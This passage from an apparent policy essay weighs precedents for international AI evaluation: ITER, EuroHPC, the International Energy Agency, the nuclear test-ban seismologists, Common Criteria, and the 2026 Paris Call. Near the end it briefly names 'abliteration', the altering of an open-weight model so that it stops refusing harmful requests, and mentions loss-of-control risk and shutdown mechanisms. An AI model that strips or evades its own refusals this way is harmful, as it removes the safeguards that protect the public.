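The steel chamber that will hold the fusion reaction, for example, has nine sections, five made by European companies and four by South Korea. The last one reached Cadarache in October 2026, and Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026) reports that the European work took 16 years. Contributions in kind also make the total cost hard to determine. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that when reporters asked Barabaschi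 for ITER's total cost in 2024, he declined to give one because the funding was so complex.

Voting rules can add to the delay. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires members to agree unanimously on the total budget, any change in cost shares, the director-general and the admission of new members. On most other matters, members seek consensus and, if that fails, hold a vote that gives more weight to those who contribute more money. Unanimity protects each government from paying for a larger project than it accepted, but it also lets one government delay spending that all the others support.

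ITER is too pessimistic a guide to an AI facility in one respect, because some of its delay is purely technical. Nobody has built such a reactor before, and changing the material of the inner wall from beryllium to tungsten added about $1 billion to the cost. An evaluation facility would buy computers that are already on the market. ITER's assembly has also gone better recently. By July 2026 workers had installed six of the nine sections with their magnets, almost half a year ahead of schedule, according to 24 Канал's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. An evaluation facility could still repeat ITER's mistake if one state supplied all the computing, another the biologists and a third the secure building, because any one of them could then stop the work.

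### EuroHPC and the gigafactories

EuroHPC is the closest precedent because it buys the sort of equipment that AI evaluators need. Seven European states signed a declaration in March 2017, an EU regulation created EuroHPC in 2018, and its first machine, Vega in Slovenia, started in April 2021. EuroHPC is a Joint Undertaking, the legal form that the Centre for Future Generations recommends for its "CERN for AI".

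EuroHPC mostly avoids the site problem by having many sites. Countries bid to host each machine, and a state that loses one competition can enter the next. The EU typically pays up to half the cost of the largest machines, and the host pays most of the rest, sometimes with partner countries. But this arrangement scatters the computing power. The Centre for Future Generations considers the AI Factories, which grew out of this network, useful for startups and academics but too small and dispersed for frontier development. Scattered sites are much less of a problem for evaluation, because testers can run separate attempts at a task on separate machines.

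Even standard equipment takes a while to buy with public money. EuroHPC chose Jülich in Germany as the site for JUPITER in June 2022, needed about 16 months to run a tender and choose a supplier, and opened the machine in September 2025. By then Nvidia was selling a newer generation of chips than the roughly 24,000 in JUPITER. Governments have good reasons to keep open tenders, which protect taxpayers from favouritism and inflated prices, but this one took well over a third of the 39 months between site selection and opening. If Anthropic kept up its pace of one Mythos version every two and a half months, it would release about 15 in that time.

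The planned AI gigafactories are a harder test. According to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, five of them are supposed to provide more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 preliminary bids from 16 member states. But the EU first had to amend EuroHPC's founding regulation, and the formal competition, planned for late 2025, slipped into 2026. A site chosen in 2026 would open in 2029 if it took as long as JUPITER. Private partners may well build faster, but the 2027 target looks optimistic.

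### Salaries and changes of government

Besides computers, a joint facility needs people who know how to test models, and a public body may struggle to hire them. The Centre for Future Generations expects that a Joint Undertaking could set its own pay, but EuroHPC, which is one, uses the EU's normal staff rules. Under those rules, an experienced specialist recruited at a middle grade earns a basic salary of roughly €100,000, a fifth of the average in the Centre's budget. The new body would need a specific exemption to pay more, and officials in other EU agencies would probably ask for one too.

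Members may also want jobs for their own citizens. ITER hires on qualifications but must also consider an "adequate distribution of posts" in relation to contributions. With 300 posts, a state that pays 40% might expect about 120, even if most of the best specialists in biological risk live elsewhere. Secondments would help with both problems, since people on loan can stay on their home institute's pay. But if the home government recalls its experts in an emergency, the joint facility will lose them when it needs them most.

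A project that takes several years will probably outlast some of the governments that agreed to it. The United States left ITER in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003. In August 2024, Britain's new Labour government shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh that the Conservatives had announced, saying its predecessors had not set aside the money. It revived the project with up to £750 million in June 2025. Only Britain bore the delay because the project was national, but in a joint facility the other partners would have been unsure for ten months whether to go ahead without Britain.

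### What happens when the largest member leaves

As an illustration, suppose five states agree to build a €500 million evaluation facility, roughly what JUPITER cost, and divide the bill in proportion to national income, as CERN does. Their national incomes are €4 trillion (A), €2.5 trillion (B), €2 trillion (C), €1 trillion (D) and €0.5 trillion (E), so A pays 40%. The table shows what each state pays, in millions of euros, if A stays and if A leaves.

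| State | Share of income | Everyone stays | A leaves before paying | A leaves after paying €80m | The same, with a €60m exit fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 200 | 0 | 80 | 140 |
| B | 25% | 125 | 208 | 175 | 150 |
| C | 20% | 100 | 167 | 140 | 120 |
| D | 10% | 50 | 83 | 70 | 60 |
| E | 5% | 25 | 42 | 35 | 30 |

If A leaves at the start, every other state's bill rises by two-thirds. B might then decide that €208 million is too much and leave as well, which would raise C's bill to €286 million, nearly three times what it agreed to. If only A leaves, the other states could instead build a €300 million facility with their original contributions, but they would get less for their money if the secure building costs the same for a smaller team.

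Now suppose that A has paid €80 million when a new government takes office. It still owes €120 million and thinks the facility's future work is worth €90 million to it. If it can leave for free, it saves €30 million by going. With an exit fee of €60 million, leaving costs more than the €30 million it would lose by staying, so it stays. The rule is that A stays if

exit fee > remaining payments − value of remaining benefits + value of any outside offer

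The last term could be important. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) warns that if middle powers tried to build a frontier lab, the United States would have strong reasons to buy off individual members. It might offer data centres or an exemption from export controls. If such an offer were worth €40 million to A, the fee would have to exceed €70 million to keep A in. An evaluation facility would threaten American companies much less than a rival lab, so Washington might not try this. But it could still offer a member early access to models if that member agreed to work only with the United States.

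An exit fee may deter a government that expects to lose an election from joining, because its successor couldn't leave cheaply, and a state that has left may refuse to pay. Leicht suggests getting members to commit most of their resources early, with no way to reclaim them. In the example, if A had paid €160 million at the start, it would owe only €40 million more for benefits worth €90 million. Staying would then be worth €50 million to A, which beats the outside offer even without an exit fee. But members that had paid early would have little financial leverage left if the project went badly.

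Existing treaties vary in how tightly they bind members. The Centre for Future Generations admires CERN's seven-year ban on withdrawal, but that ban expired in 1961, seven years after the treaty took effect. A member can now leave at the end of the financial year after it gives notice, unless the council has set a minimum period for a particular programme. The council can pair that period with a spending limit, and any participating state can block changes to either. This seems fair, because members who commit to stay can also prevent spending from growing without their consent. ITER is stricter. Members other than the host could not give notice for the first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of construction costs.

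A large contributor can also get concessions just by threatening to leave. In the late 1980s, British research advisers told their education secretary that they would eventually have to recommend leaving CERN unless Britain's contribution fell substantially, according to The Scientist's *Funding Crisis Forces Britain Closer to Pulling Out of CERN*. Britain stayed. CERN is now less exposed to such threats than the facility in the example would be. Germany, its largest contributor, pays about 20%, so its departure would raise the other members' bills by about 26%, compared with two-thirds in the example. A new facility could get similar protection by capping each state's share, although the smaller states would then pay more from the start.

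### Testing needs less time than training

The same causes can delay any joint facility, but they do far more damage to one that trains frontier models. Leicht estimates that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half of that would buy around three million advanced chips, about 125 times as many as JUPITER has, and the data centres to hold them. He says his numbers could be well off and is confident only in the order of magnitude.

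His total is more than ten times the Centre for Future Generations' budget, although the two plans are for different projects. If costs outgrew a budget that members were still negotiating, the members would have to reopen the cost shares, which would need everyone's agreement under ITER's rules.

An evaluation facility with 2,000 superchips would need about a twelfth as many as JUPITER. It also wouldn't have to replace them whenever a company bought better ones, since the main drawbacks of testing a finished model on older chips are slower runs and higher electricity use. Members could start with a provisional team on rented machines, much as CERN's founders started with five officials, and look for a permanent site later. That team could plausibly begin work within a year of a political agreement. Judging by JUPITER, a secure building of its own would probably take two to four years.

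Security could delay a joint facility further. CERN has to publish its results and stay out of military work, and its treaty lets each member withhold information it considers sensitive. EuroHPC serves mainly researchers and companies. Neither had to get several governments to approve one building for secret biology questions and unreleased models, so their records are little help in estimating how long that approval would take. The members could start by testing open-weight models while they settled the security arrangements.

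### What a crisis can speed up

Defenders of joint institutions reasonably reply that most of this history comes from ordinary times, and that governments can move much faster in a crisis. IPS Journal gives the International Energy Agency as an example. Arab oil producers began their embargo in October 1973. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, proposed joint action by consuming countries in December, and sixteen states signed the agency's founding agreement in November 1974. They applied it provisionally from that day, although it did not fully enter into force until January 1976.

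The International Energy Agency's members could move fast partly because they didn't have to build anything together, so they didn't need to agree on where to put a laboratory or whose companies would equip it. They put the agency inside the OECD in Paris, which already had offices and staff. Each member promised to hold its own emergency oil stocks at home, to cut consumption in a crisis, and to share oil if supplies fell by 7% or more. Larger oil consumers had more votes, and the sharing scheme would start automatically unless members voted to stop it.

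The agency also took longer to act than to form. When the Iranian revolution cut oil supplies in 1979, the overall loss stayed below the 7% trigger, so the members did not activate the sharing scheme, even though prices more than doubled. They first released stocks together in January 1991, during the Gulf War, more than sixteen years after they signed the agreement. Even before then, the stocks may have helped by reassuring markets. But a trigger that suited one crisis may not suit the next, which would be a particular danger for AI because its dangerous capabilities keep changing.

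A crisis can also speed up construction. Leicht points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied natural gas within ten months after losing Russian supplies in 2022. Germany acted alone, under a special law that shortened planning procedures, and it leased ships to process the gas rather than waiting for permanent plants. States that urgently needed to test AI models could similarly rent computers and let one government run the facility for the others.

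The energy precedent fits AI badly in one way. The energy agency's founding members were mostly oil importers with a common problem, and the United States, the largest consumer among them, led the effort. In AI, most of the other states would be importers, but the United States is the main supplier. Its government might want to lead after an accident that hurt Americans. If it instead kept new models at home, as it did in September 2026, the other states could still set up a joint body within a year, but they would have fewer models to test. The energy agency managed without France, which refused to join in 1974 and stayed out until 1992, but France didn't control the oil supply as the United States controls most of the supply of AI models.

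## Whether small steps lead to deeper commitments

Governments that can't build a joint facility quickly may still hope that smaller agreements will grow, as supporters of the step-by-step approach expect. In Belfield's plan, scientists begin by comparing tests, and their work eventually supports inspections. Critics expect states to cooperate where it requires little of them and then stop. The Network's guidance of July 2026 fits both views, because all ten members accepted it but following it requires little of them.

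### Why good compliance can mislead

By the early 1990s, a group of scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their international agreements, even when nobody punishes violations. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist George Downs describes them as arguing that formal enforcement provisions are "almost irrelevant". They blamed most breaches on vague treaties, weak administrations or sudden social and economic changes, and recommended talks, technical help and openness rather than sanctions.

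*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts the record of high compliance but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. States choose which agreements to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the agreement requires little of them. The paper compares this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

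An agreement's depth, or how far it changes what states do, is one measure of how much it demands of them. By that measure, some famous treaties look modest. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 would have let the superpowers' nuclear weapons increase by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in emissions covered by the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, came before states ratified it.

Where cooperation did deepen, enforcement usually grew too. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed to much deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where only a unanimous vote can stop a ruling. (This has not proved permanent. In December 2019 the organisation's appeals body could no longer hear new cases, because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.)

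Downs and colleagues also model two states that each start with a 100% tariff. If the states value next year's benefits at 95% of this year's, threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% tariff cut. Even threatening to end the deal forever can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

### When states will keep a deal

The same logic works in a simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states decide whether to keep an agreement. Each state's payoff depends on what both do:

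- R, the reward, is what each gets if both keep the agreement.
- T, the temptation, is what a state gets if it breaks the agreement while the other keeps it.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both break it.
- S is what a state gets if it keeps the agreement while the other breaks it.

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, so in a single round each state does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. Keeping the agreement can become the better choice when the rounds repeat. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round. Suppose each state keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then never cooperates again.

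A state that always keeps the agreement gets R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that breaks it gets T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

S drops out because neither state expects the other to break the agreement first. The table applies the formula to some invented payoffs.

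| Agreement | R | T | P | Lowest δ that sustains it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Deep | 5 | 15 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Deep, but a state that breaks it keeps part of its gain | 5 | 15 | 3 | 5/6 |

The deep agreement would give each state 5 per round rather than 2, but it is harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the reward for cooperating.

δ depends on more than patience. If a government values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's but sees only a 70% chance that the agreement will survive the next election, its δ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. That is plenty for the shallow agreement and slightly too little for the deep one.

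Sharing test methods looks like the shallow agreement, or like one that is even easier to keep. An institute that secretly ignored the shared method would save some effort, but it couldn't compare its scores with anyone else's. If the payoff from cheating (T) is lower than the payoff from cooperating (R), states have no reason to cheat, and the agreement holds at any discount factor (δ). An outsider can therefore learn very little from the members' acceptance of the July guidance about whether they would keep a promise they had reason to break.

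Delaying a release is much closer to the deep agreement. Suppose two governments promise to hold back any model that fails a cyber test. If only one keeps the promise, the other country's developer may permanently win customers from its rival. The threat of ending the agreement is then weaker, as in the table's last row, because ending it wouldn't bring those customers back.

The game fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that each state can hurt the other by withdrawing the same kind of cooperation. That is roughly true of the United States and China, but Kenya has no frontier model to release in retaliation against the United States. Most Network members would have to find another penalty, such as refusing to buy the model, or rely on the American government's own interest in a delay.

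### How repeated work could change the payoffs

Gradualists can accept all of this and still object that the payoffs can change. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they complain that governments don't know how to produce such changes on purpose.

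Joint technical work might produce some of them. If institutes could test a model in three days rather than three weeks, a promise to test before release would burden developers much less, so T would fall. If the tests found flaws that governments cared about, R would rise. With R at 8 instead of 5, the deep agreement in the table needs a δ of only 7/15, or about 0.47.

Joint work can also make cheating easier to detect. Suppose a state discovers a breach in any given round with probability q. With P at zero, the condition becomes

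δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + qR)

If states discover only half of all breaches, the deep agreement needs a δ of 0.8. If they discover 90%, it needs about 0.69, which is almost as low as if they discovered every breach.

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists improved detection in this way by measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and hadn't ratified it. After the joint measurements they agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as having helped progress on arms control, although relations were also improving quickly at the time.

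States can sometimes choose a rule that is easier to check. For more than twenty years, governments tried with little success to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea. In 1978 they began requiring separate ballast tanks, which an inspector could see in port. According to the research that Downs and colleagues cite, owners complied almost perfectly, even though the tanks were expensive. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its owner about $20,000 a day.

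The same could work for AI. An inspector would struggle to establish whether a model is "safe", but could easily check whether an outside institute had tested it before its release. Finding a model that a developer used only internally would still take inspections, whistleblowers or some way to monitor data centres.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation even between rivals, because it carries less risk of leaking secrets or advancing dangerous capabilities. A critic would reply that states start where cooperation is safe, so success there doesn't predict whether they will cooperate when it is risky.

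### The seismologists who prepared for a treaty

The Group of Scientific Experts is probably the gradualists' best example. It spent twenty years working out how to detect secret nuclear tests, and for most of that time governments weren't negotiating the treaty that would use its work.

An underground explosion may leave no trace in the air, but it shakes the ground, as an earthquake does. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to tell the two apart. A British proposal called for about 170 monitoring posts. The Soviets estimated that this system would leave 20 larger events a year needing inspection, while the Americans estimated 100. The difference mattered because the Soviet government disliked foreign inspectors. The system was never built, and the test ban of 1963 left underground tests legal.

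After another expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by one of the Group's members. The disarmament conference in Geneva created such a group in July 1976 and told it to specify a world network of seismic stations, the links between them, and the centres that would process their data. The experts could do this without settling whether their governments should accept a ban.

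The Group then ran three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| Trial | What states exchanged | Where they analysed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | Short descriptions of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mostly over the weather services' network | Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1991 | The same descriptions plus full recordings, over faster links | Up to four centres, in the same cities |
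| 1995–2000 | Real-time data, from a planned 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations | One prototype centre, in Arlington |

The Soviet Union missed the first meeting but joined within a year, according to Console. A United Nations report lists 32 countries, including China, India, Iran, Kenya, the Soviet Union and the United States, whose experts had presented national research to the Group by the time of the second trial. More than 50 countries took part in the third trial. The prototype centre's staff catalogued over 99,000 seismic events and then passed their software to the treaty organisation's permanent data centre in Vienna. Many of the Group's experts later worked for that organisation or represented their countries there.

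Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the trials formed the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre that was heavily involved, so they might be expected to think well of the Group. But the treaty also provides some indirect evidence. It uses four monitoring technologies, and the Group had concentrated on one, seismic monitoring. In 1996, NORSAR judged that this was the most developed of the four and gave the Group much of the credit.

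According to the CTBTO, which runs the monitoring system, the Group's experts progressed "in fits and starts" and kept the idea of a ban alive while governments lacked the political will for one. The Group did not create that will. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and Russia, France and the United States then suspended testing (Johnson 2009, *Unfinished Business*). Formal negotiations ran from January 1994 to September 1996, when the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3. Without the Group's work, diplomats would probably have needed longer to design the monitoring system, and might have missed what Ringdal and colleagues call a "window of political opportunity".

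Downs and colleagues would also question how deep the treaty was. They warn that arms agreements from the end of the Cold War can look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system whose behaviour the agreements were meant to change had collapsed. Similarly, Russia and the United States had already stopped testing before the test ban, so joining it meant continuing what they were already doing. The ban meant a bigger change for China and France, which both carried out tests in 1996.

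The ban still isn't legally in force. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists 178 ratifications, so a few governments can hold up a treaty that a large majority have accepted.

The monitoring system runs anyway. By late 2021 the organisation had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities, and the system had detected all six North Korean tests. The organisation's secretariat supplies data, but member states decide whether a country has broken the treaty. Cooperation on measurement has therefore gone much further than the legal commitment it was supposed to support. This is more encouraging for gradualists who want shared evidence than for those who expect that evidence to produce a binding ban.

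### Accepting one another's security tests

The Common Criteria arrangement is a closer precedent for mutual recognition. In the 1990s, a company selling firewalls or operating systems to several governments might have to pay for a separate security evaluation in each country. The United States, Canada and several European states merged their competing rules into one standard, the Common Criteria. In October 1998, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to recognise certificates issued under it. About thirty countries now take part.

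The vendor first writes a "security target" describing what its product should protect and how. A licensed laboratory, usually a private company that the vendor pays, tests the product against that document. A government-approved body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members accept without repeating the test. Some members accept certificates but don't issue them. Before a new member can issue certificates, experts from other members observe how it handles real products, and they are supposed to check again at least every five years.

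The standard has seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not how secure it is. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4, but in 2014 they cut this to level 2 for most products. They still recognise certificates up to level 4 if the evaluation followed a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and tests that governments, laboratories and companies write together for one type of product, such as network equipment.

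The members narrowed the arrangement partly because certificates at the same level could mean quite different things. A vendor could write a security target that left out an awkward feature, and laboratories in different countries could interpret the same requirement differently. Level 4 evaluations often took a year or more, by which time the vendor might be selling a newer version. The American authorities had already begun to replace general assurance levels with detailed profiles for each type of product, and they pushed the other members to do the same.

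Gradualists could reasonably call this progress. After sixteen years of working together, the members knew which results they could rely on and started writing more precise tests. But each type of product needs its own profile, which takes a lot of work to write, and the arrangement became shallower for products without one.

The technical explanation also can't fully explain why the larger group narrowed its commitments, because a smaller group of European states using the same standard went on recognising level 4 certificates among themselves, and higher levels for smart cards and a few similar products. These states had fewer certification bodies to trust, experienced laboratories, and an industry that needed the higher levels. Their commitments have since deepened, as the EU turned their cooperation into a certification scheme under EU law, which began to apply in February 2025.

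This fits Downs and colleagues' argument about enforcement. The worldwide arrangement has no legal force, and a member can refuse a certificate when it is protecting classified information. The other members can criticise a weak certification body but have few ways to penalise its government, so their easiest remedy is to recognise less. The European states, by contrast, could rely on common courts and legislation.

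A similar arrangement for AI would face the same problems sooner. In the institutes' pilot exercise, it took three teams to work out that software had lowered one score. A product certificate also covers a particular version, but developers may update a model, its safeguards or the software around it every few weeks. National institutes could start by recognising one narrow test for one named version of a model, with the questions, settings and scoring fixed in advance. Following the lesson from 2014, they should write the detailed profile before they promise to accept the results.

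### The Network's direction since 2024

The Network is only two years old, so it can't fairly be expected to have inspections or a treaty yet. To help assess whether its members are moving towards either, the table compares the period of the joint exercises with the time since.

| Measure | November 2024 to July 2025 | August 2025 to early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | Shared methods for particular exercises | Voluntary guidance on testing; no mutual recognition |
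| Money | Staff on loan; more than $11 million in pledges from members and foundations for research on AI-generated content | No common budget made public |
| Participation | Institutes running models rose from three to four to six; the United States missed the third exercise | Ten members; American officials hosted a meeting and supplied the draft for the July guidance |
| Published joint tests | Three | No new exercise found by October 2026 |

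The Network's guidance is more detailed than anything its members had in 2024, but no more demanding. No public record suggests that an institute has skipped a test because another member had already done it, or that a government has changed a decision because of a Network rule. Members may have done either privately, for instance after Britain tested Mythos, but that would be due more to the bilateral agreements than to the Network.

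Far more money has gone to the national institutes than to the Network's joint work. This matters because, as Adan and colleagues argue, project-by-project funding can pay for a good evaluation but doesn't sustain the capacity to keep evaluating. They note that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, as far as public records show, no dedicated computing power.

Participation is the most encouraging measure. Twice as many institutes ran models in the third exercise as in the first. The United States stayed involved under an administration that dislikes international AI rules. It was absent from the third exercise, but that isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the Soviet Union missed the seismologists' first meeting.

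The lack of new joint tests over fifteen months is harder to excuse. The agents that companies released in 2026 could do far more than those the Network tested in July 2025, so a method that nobody has tried jointly on recent models may already be out of date. The seismologists could wait seven years between their first and second trials because earthquakes were much the same in 1991 as in 1984.

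The Group of Scientific Experts also had a clearer purpose than the Network. Its members knew what system they were designing, though not whether governments would ever want it, and each trial tested more of that system. The Group met about twice a year and reached its 39th session by August 1994. The Network's exercises taught its members a good deal but didn't build towards a particular agreement. Members could give the Network a comparable task without promising anything further. For example, they might ask it to design a procedure for warning one another about a dangerous model within 48 hours, and to rehearse this every six months on a newly released open-weight model.

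So far, the critics' account fits the Network better. Its members have become better at testing and have agreed on more of the details, but they have not made commitments that would require them to give something up. The gradualists may still be right about the longer run, since the seismologists had achieved little politically after two years. For the evidence to support the gradualists, the Network would need to resume joint tests and get at least a small regular budget, and one member would have to rely on another's result when it would have been easier not to.

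## Which states should belong

An institute that accepts another's test result has to trust the people who produced it, which is easier in a group of five than in a group of thirty. A small group can also share sensitive information that a broad group mostly can't. But developers have more reason to follow a broad group's standards, and a broad group can warn more of the people whom a dangerous model might harm.

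### Secrets and standards

Every new member of a group adds some risk for all the others, because one leak is enough to spoil the test questions. Suppose each member has a 2% chance per year of leaking its partners' questions, a figure invented for illustration. If leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n members is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% a year for five members, 18% for ten and 36% for 22. Better security would lower each member's risk but not eliminate it.

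The Five Eyes alliance has stayed small. Britain and the United States signed its founding agreement in 1946, Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand followed in 1956. No other state has joined since. Even in a group this small, one person was able to expose several members' operations. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an American contractor, gave journalists files that revealed British, Canadian and Australian operations as well as American ones.

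Adding members usually helps a body that sets standards. A developer might ignore an incident form that two countries use, but probably wouldn't ignore one that thirty use. More members also bring more incident reports and cover more languages. Kenya, for example, helped test safeguards in Swahili.

### Admitting members one at a time

The usual worry about a broad group is that its least willing members will weaken the rules. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that cooperation often ends up deeper if the keenest states found the group and admit others later than if everyone joins at once.

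A simplified example shows one way this can happen. Five states are choosing a minimum number of days for independent testing before a model's release. State A wants 30 days, B 25, C 20, D 10 and E 5. They start with no minimum, change it one day at a time, and need four-fifths of the members to agree to each change.

| Founders | Votes needed at the start | Minimum they reach | Minimum after all five have joined |
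| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 4 of 5 | 10 days | 10 days |
| A, B and C | 3 of 3 | 20 days | 20 days |

If all five states start together, D and E will block any minimum above 10 days. If A, B and C start alone, they can agree on a minimum of 20 days, the most C will accept. D and E would like to lower the minimum when they join, but that takes four votes and they have only two.

D and E will join on those terms only if the group offers them something worth the longer wait, such as early warnings. For an AI body, the United States' membership would matter most, but it already has the models, so the founders would have little to offer it. A large state that joins late can also demand new terms. Britain joined the European Community in 1973 under rules that the six founders had written, asked to renegotiate its terms the next year, and won a lasting rebate in 1984.

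Michael Gilligan, by contrast, argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off arises when every member has to adopt the same policy. If members can promise different amounts, a reluctant state doesn't weaken the others' commitments. In the example, A could still require 30 days while E required five, which is five more than E had before. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked somewhat like this, since it gave developing countries ten extra years to make their cuts.

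Gilligan's solution, letting members make different commitments, suits some parts of AI evaluation better than others. States can easily promise different amounts of money, staff or reporting. Different testing periods are less useful, because once a model is on sale in a state with a short period, people in a state with a longer one may be able to use it over the internet. The solution works worst for secrecy, because one careless member can expose the test questions that all members share. It therefore makes sense to choose members separately for each function, with a few states sharing weapons tests and many more sharing incident definitions.

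### Who has joined what

Governments have already formed several overlapping groups. The table compares the Network and the Five Eyes with two declarations from autumn 2026. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control in September to seek testing before deployment. The Paris Call came out of President Macron's meeting on 9 November.

| Group | Members or confirmed signatories | Notable absentees |
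| --- | --- | --- |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | France, Japan |
| The Network | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | China, India |
| Call for Control | 22 signatories, including the leaders of Canada, Finland and Norway | United States, China; United Kingdom as of 22 September |
| Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | United States, China, Japan; no confirmation for the United Kingdom |

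Press reports differ on who signed the Paris Call. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan among the first endorsers, while BetaKit counts only Canada and five other countries.

The official lists conflict too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the six states in the table. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists the same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

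The Dutch list probably shows who attended. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) names the governments whose leaders joined the meeting, and with France, the host, they are the same nine governments as on the Dutch list. Japan's government decided not to join the declaration, ASCII.jp reported. The British government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says the prime minister took part but doesn't mention a signature. The Canadian page describes its list as open to new endorsements, so Britain or Sierra Leone may have joined later, but only six governments appear on both the Dutch and Canadian lists.

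The company counts differ for a similar reason. Executives from seven companies attended, while the Canadian list names ten that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Google and Meta did not sign. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, which the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio leads.

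Canada is the only state in all four groups. Neither the United States nor Britain is a confirmed signatory of either declaration. Finland and Norway joined both declarations but have no seats of their own in the Network, although the EU's membership covers Finland. So most of the governments keenest to call for oversight are not the ones with the most experience of testing.

Britain has stayed out of such texts before. In February 2025 it and the United States refused to sign the final statement of the Paris AI summit. A British spokesperson said the statement didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper. In September 2026 campaigners urged Britain to back the Call for Control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). The government may have stayed out to avoid annoying Washington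 while it was trying to regain access to American models, but it has not given that as a reason.

The groups also differ in how democratic their members are. In its 2025 ratings, Freedom House, an American research organisation, classed Bahrain as "not free" and Singapore and Kenya as "partly free". This hardly matters for a public collection of test results, but it matters more for the Paris Call's promise that people can report dangers without retaliation, since in 2018 a Bahraini court sentenced a human rights campaigner to five years in prison for his tweets. But Singapore has led every joint testing exercise, so the Network might lose one of its most active institutes if it admitted only full democracies.

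### What the Paris Call promises

Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories mention the Network as a group that could make methods and results easier to compare across regions.

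The signatories also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools, protocols for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, risk assessments and results. This is one of the firmer promises because outsiders will be able to check whether the repository exists. But each signatory decides what is sensitive, so an institute could meet this commitment by publishing a few harmless results.

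**Responsibility.** All signatories promise independent evaluation and "strict compliance" with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Outside the EU, the signatory states have few such standards for frontier models, so the promise of compliance is less demanding there. Governments also recognise that their laws should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

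Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which mostly exempts models not yet on the market. Developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", in which someone alters an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but don't commit to a particular remedy.

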